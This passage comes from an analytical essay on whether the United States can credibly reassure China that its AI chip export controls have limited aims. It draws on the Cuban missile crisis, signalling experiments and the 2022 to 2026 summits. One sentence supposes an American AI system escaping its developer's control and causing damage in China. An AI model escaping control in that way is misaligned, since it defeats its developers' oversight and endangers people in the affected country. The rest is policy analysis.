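The pledge worked alongside a threat of war. According to Quek, the intelligence Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement on 26 October included a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Kennedy had also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Both steps would have made a war less harmful to the United States, so they made the threat more believable. Khrushchev had strong reasons to want a deal, and the pledge made one acceptable to him.

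Kennedy did not have a reputation for restraint towards Cuba, since his government had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But his pledge not to invade ruled out an act that the whole world would see, and Moscow could have retaliated elsewhere if he had broken it. The Americans could also check from the air that the missiles were leaving. The United States did not invade Cuba in the Soviet Union's remaining 29 years, although it kept trying to get rid of Castro by other means.

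A comparable promise about chips would be narrow. Washington might promise not to restrict chips below a certain performance level for five years, and any Chinese buyer could tell whether it had kept its word. A statement that the United States does not want to contain China would be much harder to check.

The case gives less reason to expect that a state that fears for its survival will believe such a pledge. In 1962 the pledge had to convince Khrushchev, although it was the Cuban government that was in danger of invasion. Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted, was furious. Khrushchev also had something to trade, whereas the chip controls come with no deal for Beijing.

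### What people believe in experiments

An experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, is the closest test of whether a record of restraint makes a promise more believable. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu. China said it wanted peaceful relations, but threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused.

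The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others read that the United States was. Some read that China had kept to a deal with Vietnam over other islands for the past five years, and others read that it had gone back and demanded more.

Chinese strength raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the promise by about a third of a point, had no significant effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. These results support the idea that a powerful state can reassure others without looking weak. Strength still helped China overall, because it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the promise.

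By this logic, Beijing will judge an American promise partly by how Washington has treated others, including Libya, whose ruler it helped overthrow, and Iran, whose nuclear agreement it abandoned. But reputation explained only about 2% of the variation in how much respondents believed a promise.

How people react to a signal probably depends partly on what they already think. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun used two survey experiments to study how Americans reacted to costly signals from Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. An American concession might therefore encourage officials in Beijing who already favoured compromise and leave the more suspicious ones unmoved. The surveys on perspective-taking suggest that some Chinese people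 might also see a concession as weakness and push harder.

A signal can also fail without the sender noticing. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran games in which players with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay to show it, as theory predicts. But opponents were equally likely to back down whether or not a player had paid. An American president who had taken a political risk to reassure Beijing might assume that Beijing had understood, and treat Beijing's next precaution as bad faith.

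Researchers disagree about whether leaders can reassure a rival by making public promises. In theory, a leader who breaks such a promise loses support, a penalty known as audience costs. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Yoder is more doubtful, noting that Takei and Paolino failed to replicate earlier findings of this kind in 2023 and that the earlier experiments involved a single hypothetical crisis. A promise about AI might have to last through several elections, and voters may forget it by then.

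### From survey respondents to leaders

These experiments suggest that signals of limited aims would help most if Beijing were still unsure what Washington wanted, and if the promise were specific enough to check and breaking it would hurt Washington. Such signals would help much less if Chinese leaders had already decided that Washington wanted to remove the Communist Party from power. They would also do little if Beijing feared the size of the American lead itself, because a promise about intentions would not reduce that lead.

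How well the results apply to real leaders depends partly on who took part. Students who play games for money have only a little at stake, and they have never run a country. Surveys of the public cover a wider range of people, but respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. Cebul and colleagues argue that leaders think further ahead than the public and so should pay more attention to whether a promise will last. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. But they also describe elites as less inclined to take risks when facing losses, which is hard to reconcile with Sheffer and colleagues' finding that serving politicians were at least as prone to the usual errors as other citizens.

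The best evidence from real politicians comes from Israel. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Kertzer reported in 2018 that members of the Israeli parliament responded to costly signals much as the public did. The politicians' responses varied a good deal, and depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. A signal that persuaded one leader might therefore fail to persuade a successor who had the same training and read the same reports.

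That study tested threats, though, and Cebul and colleagues asked Americans whether they would trust China. Nobody has run the experiment that matters most here, which would be to ask senior Chinese officials whether they believed an American promise about chips. Those officials would have intelligence reports, long memories of earlier American policy, and a leader who has said publicly that the United States is trying to contain their country. The existing studies can suggest which kinds of promise would help reassure them, but not whether they would be reassured enough to prevent a war.

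## American attempts to signal limited aims, 2022 to 2026

American officials have assured Beijing since 2022 that their aims are limited. Their record is only a rough test of whether reassurance works, because the Biden and Trump administrations both tightened controls while they talked and went about reassuring Beijing in very different ways.

### From the largest possible lead to a small yard

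In May 2022, five months before the first broad controls on AI chips, Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave a speech on China. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, he said Washington would not block China's economic growth or try to change its political system.

That September, President Biden's national security adviser described a more ambitious goal. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also praised the technology controls on Russia for showing that such measures could impose costs on adversaries, and he called American leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative.

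A government could want the largest possible lead in a few technologies and still leave the rest of China's economy alone. But Washington announced the chip controls three weeks after the speech, so Chinese analysts already had a senior official's explanation for them, and it was mostly about staying ahead.

Biden met Xi Jinping in Bali that November. According to an account published by China's State Council, Biden said that the United States respected China's system and did not seek to change it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Xi replied that Washington should honour its commitments "instead of talking in one way and acting in another". Beijing evidently doubted the pledge but still published it, perhaps so that it could quote Biden's words back at him.

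Yellen gave the fullest assurances in April 2023. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, she said that Washington did not intend its national security measures to give it an economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She admitted that the measures might have economic effects, and promised to keep them narrow, explain them to Beijing and listen to complaints about unintended consequences. She also promised further action over human rights in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet, and warned of severe consequences if Chinese companies helped Russia evade sanctions. Those may be good causes, but they gave Beijing reasons to expect new restrictions whatever it did about weapons.

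A week later, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023) gave the policy its slogan, a "small yard and high fence". Sullivan denied Beijing's charge that the controls were a "technology blockade" and said they would stay focused on technology that could shift the military balance. He did not say whether Washington still wanted the largest possible lead.

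Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) quotes Sullivan as saying in October 2024 that the yard was small and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly". The word "needlessly" weakens the promise considerably, because the government making it also decides what is needed. Washington tightened the chip controls again in early December.

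### What an observer in Beijing could see

American restrictions expanded almost every year, despite speeches promising limited aims. The biggest expansion was the 50% rule of September 2025, which extended the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. According to The Wire's *The many blunders of Trump's China policy*, the rule increased the number of blacklisted Chinese companies from 1,100 to 20,000. Washington suspended it a month later in return for rare earths. Beijing welcomed the suspension, but its officials could reasonably conclude that a shortage of rare-earth magnets had narrowed the restrictions after American assurances had failed to.

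A government can add rules without widening its aims. It has to write new ones when companies design chips that fall just below a limit, or rent chips they cannot buy. Some of the new American rules closed loopholes like these, while others restricted more technology, which in Sullivan's terms enlarged the yard. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds apart.

The Trump administration made less effort than Biden's to present American aims as limited. In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it American policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance". His administration also made chip deals of a kind that Biden's had avoided. When it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, he announced that the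 US government would take 25% of the revenue. Either decision might have reassured Beijing if Washington had presented it as restraint. Lutnick's explanation would worry any buyer who feared a later cut-off, and Copeland warns about this kind of dependence in his theory of trade expectations.

Members of Congress, however, sought tighter restrictions. The Associated Press reports that the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Some critics thought the "small yard" approach did not go far enough. In a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan's 2023 speech, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued that the United States needed to decouple from China altogether.

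Less than two months after Sullivan's speech, China's representative at the United Nations used its slogan to attack "some countries" for building small yards and high fences around technology, according to Trivium China's *Ain't no yard small enough, ain't no fence high enough* (2023).

### Why a rule about weapons also slows the economy

Even if the administration meant everything in Yellen's speech, it would have struggled to prove it, because the same chips have both military and commercial uses. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls the ease of telling military from civilian uses "distinguishability" and argues that it depends on a country's institutions as well as on the technology. Distinguishability is low where the state can direct private companies and where civilian and military industry are closely connected. Both conditions exist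 in China, and Xi has strengthened them.

Kot writes that from the 1990s Washington approved exports of dual-use goods for civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As officials lost confidence that they could tell these exports apart, they moved towards restrictions on China as a whole. Kot warns that a single case cannot prove the theory.

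Suppose China buys a million advanced chips a year and its armed forces use 20,000 of them. If American officials can identify 90% of the military purchases and block only those, 2,000 chips reach the armed forces and civilian companies lose nothing. If China's military and civilian industries become so entangled that officials can identify only half, 10,000 get through. A ban on all sales would stop them, but would also deny 980,000 chips to civilian companies. An American government could therefore move from a mild policy to one that looks like economic warfare without changing its aim. Kot quotes an industry expert who told the *New York Times* that if he had heard of the October 2022 rules five years earlier, he would have assumed the two countries were at war.

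The details of a rule can still be evidence of its aims. The remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts systems that recommend products or videos, an exemption that a government trying to damage China's consumer economy would have had little reason to include. But the rule also restricts renting chips, which may be the easiest way to serve civilian customers safely, because a data centre's operator can check who is using the chips and switch them off. One might expect an administration worried only about weapons to license a fair number of ordinary Chinese companies. The licences that BIS grants or refuses in early 2027 should therefore be better evidence of American aims than anything officials have said about the rule.

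Beijing could also make narrow controls more practical for Washington by keeping its military suppliers separate from the rest of its technology industry and letting foreigners verify the separation. Beijing has spent years doing the opposite, for reasons that have little to do with chips.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists less friendly American actions from around the same time: sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American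 AI, and charges against a Californian mayor for working as a Chinese agent. Prosecutors unsealed those charges 48 hours before Trump landed.

American and Chinese experts disagreed about how much the summit had changed. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative American assessment, found few major deals and no change in the underlying competition. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, concluding that the meeting had put AI issues in a more pragmatic frame. By July, however, Asia Times (2026) was reporting that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter controls. They interpreted a conciliatory step as weakness, much as the Chinese respondents did in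 the perspective-taking surveys.

At the Washington summit in September, the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They extended the trade truce by two months. The guardrails were minimal, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

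Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). Bessent said at one point that the promise covered any military decision and at another that it covered major operations, which might exclude a single drone strike. The commitment extends a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

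The remote-access rule took effect on the day of that meeting. Beijing could read the timing as an insult or as a deliberate show of firmness, but American domestic politics may explain it better, since the administration was under pressure to close loopholes.

BIS published the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also pressed Chinese officials to set up the incident channel. Beijing therefore cannot treat the rule as the work of hawks whom friendlier officials had failed to restrain.

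### Cheap or costly?

Most of these signals were cheap, because a government with wider aims would have sent them too.

| American act | Cost to Washington | Would a government with wider aims have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the controls as a small yard | Almost none | Yes |
| Pledging not to change China's system | Small, though Beijing can quote the pledge | Yes |
| Suspending the 50% rule | Weaker controls, in return for rare earths | Yes, to get the rare earths |
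| Approving H200 sales | Part of the lead in compute | Only for money, leverage or some other gain |
| Setting up an AI incident channel | Little so far | Yes |
| Agreeing to keep humans in military AI decisions | Little, if commanders want control anyway | Yes |

The H200 decision is the exception, because it gave up something Washington would have kept under Sullivan's 2022 goal. It could have been a strong signal, but Washington had other reasons to sell, including the revenue, and the lead hardly shrank because Chinese companies bought few of the chips. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips.

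He also said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and called Trump's position "a very firm line". Beijing therefore knows the most it can expect, but reassuring it would also require a guaranteed minimum, which no American official seems to have offered.

Maintaining the incident channel requires little sacrifice now, but using it could require more. If an American AI system accidentally caused damage in China or escaped its developer's control, the US government would reveal a weakness to its main rival by reporting the incident promptly. The report would give Beijing useful information and might make it less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Until one side uses the channel, its existence is very weak evidence of either side's aims.

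Trump's personal warmth is limited in a different way, because it may not outlast his presidency. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if he means it, his term ends in January 2029, his party lost the midterm elections, and a Chinese planner worried about the balance of compute in 2030 would have to guess what his successor will want.

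### RAND's advice to renounce victory

In October 2025, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain of RAND suggested a more direct approach in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*. They advised Washington to reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. On technology, they wanted the United States to say that it did not seek to slow China's general economic development, and to name areas of science and technology that it would not restrict. The two countries would also agree to limit their efforts to undermine each other's progress. These proposals, particularly the list of unrestricted areas, would be easier for Beijing to check than Sullivan's slogan.

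Mazarr and colleagues gave this advice while treating the rivalry as real. They call some of China's behaviour predatory and aggressive, and pair each reassurance with firmness. For example, they propose that both governments warn that interference with their domestic laboratories, data centres or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response. The Japan Times' *Stability and US-China competition* (2025) therefore cautioned against seeing the report as a historic shift in American thinking about China.

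RAND promoted *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in its newsletter on 16 October and then withdrew it. The only explanation on the report's web page is that it is under further review. A commentator in The Wire blames an outcry over its advice on Taiwan, but RAND has not confirmed this, and its policy allows it to withdraw work over quality or for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a suspicious reader in Beijing could take the withdrawal as a sign that nobody in Washington is allowed to recommend accepting the party's legitimacy, although three years earlier Biden had come close to telling Xi that he accepted it.

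The main objection to such reassurance is that it invites pressure. Mazarr and colleagues quote former congressman Mike Gallagher, who argued that persistently seeking dialogue instead of containment would create a "permissive environment" for Xi's ambitions and so invite war. Critics of détente with the Soviet Union made a similar argument in the 1970s.

China's behaviour since the 2025 truce partly supports this objection. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, says that rare-earth shipments remained far below their earlier level and that Beijing had made only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it had promised. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that Beijing had gained "strategic space" while Washington had gained nothing. But a government that distrusts American promises would also hold back part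 of its side of a bargain. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had "learned their lesson" and would now keep its promises step by step.

Slow deliveries of farm goods are also much less serious than war. The objection applies more to some reassurances than to others. Selling China better chips would strengthen it, but saying that the United States does not seek to overthrow the Communist Party would give China no new means of pressure.

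In the RAND report, Mazarr and colleagues observe that the two sides disagree about what a stable status quo would be, which is a more troubling problem for the report's advice. Washington wants to preserve American leadership in science and technology, and Beijing regards that as a way of constraining China. If they are right, an American promise to go no further than the present arrangement would not satisfy Beijing, even if Beijing believed it.

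### Did the signals fail, or did Washington never really send them?

The timing gives little sign that the early statements worked. Four months after Biden's pledge in Bali, Xi publicly accused the United States of containment, encirclement and suppression. Less than three months after the speeches by Yellen and Sullivan, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Relations calmed after the October 2025 truce, but by then Washington was talking about dominance and had largely stopped describing its restrictions as a "small yard".

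The American assurances made two claims. The first, that the controls were not meant to hold back China's technology, failed to reassure Beijing, mainly because it was only partly true. Washington wanted to slow Chinese AI and said so often enough for Beijing to notice. Better signalling could not have made this claim credible without a change of policy.

The claim that Washington does not want to bring down the Communist Party matters more for the risk of desperate escalation, and it may well be true. But American leaders have hardly tried to signal it, since they supported it only with words. Meanwhile, officials gave several different reasons for the controls and kept the right to extend them. They never made a specific promise about chips that carried a penalty for breaking it and then kept that promise through a dispute.

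The summits look like a partial success. In November 2026 the two leaders met as planned on the day a new American restriction took effect. Beijing's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and the AI talks continued. Regular contact may have led Beijing to treat new rules as ordinary irritations. Shen said the Chinese see such "noises as a natural part of the relationship".

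It is hard to attribute even Beijing's calm to American signals, because so much else changed at the same time. China had discovered how much leverage rare earths gave it, its companies could still rent or smuggle chips, and its leaders may have been overconfident about domestic production. They also had good reason to be patient with a president who liked making deals. Any of these could have kept Beijing calm even without American assurances.

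A clearer test of whether American aims are limited would be a promise that Washington had a strong reason to break. Suppose it guaranteed Chinese companies access to a certain class of chip until 2030, and Beijing then cut off magnet exports in an unrelated dispute. A government that only wanted leverage would suspend the guarantee within days. If Washington kept allowing the sales, Chinese officials would see it keep to a limit under pressure, which nothing it has done since 2022 has shown them.
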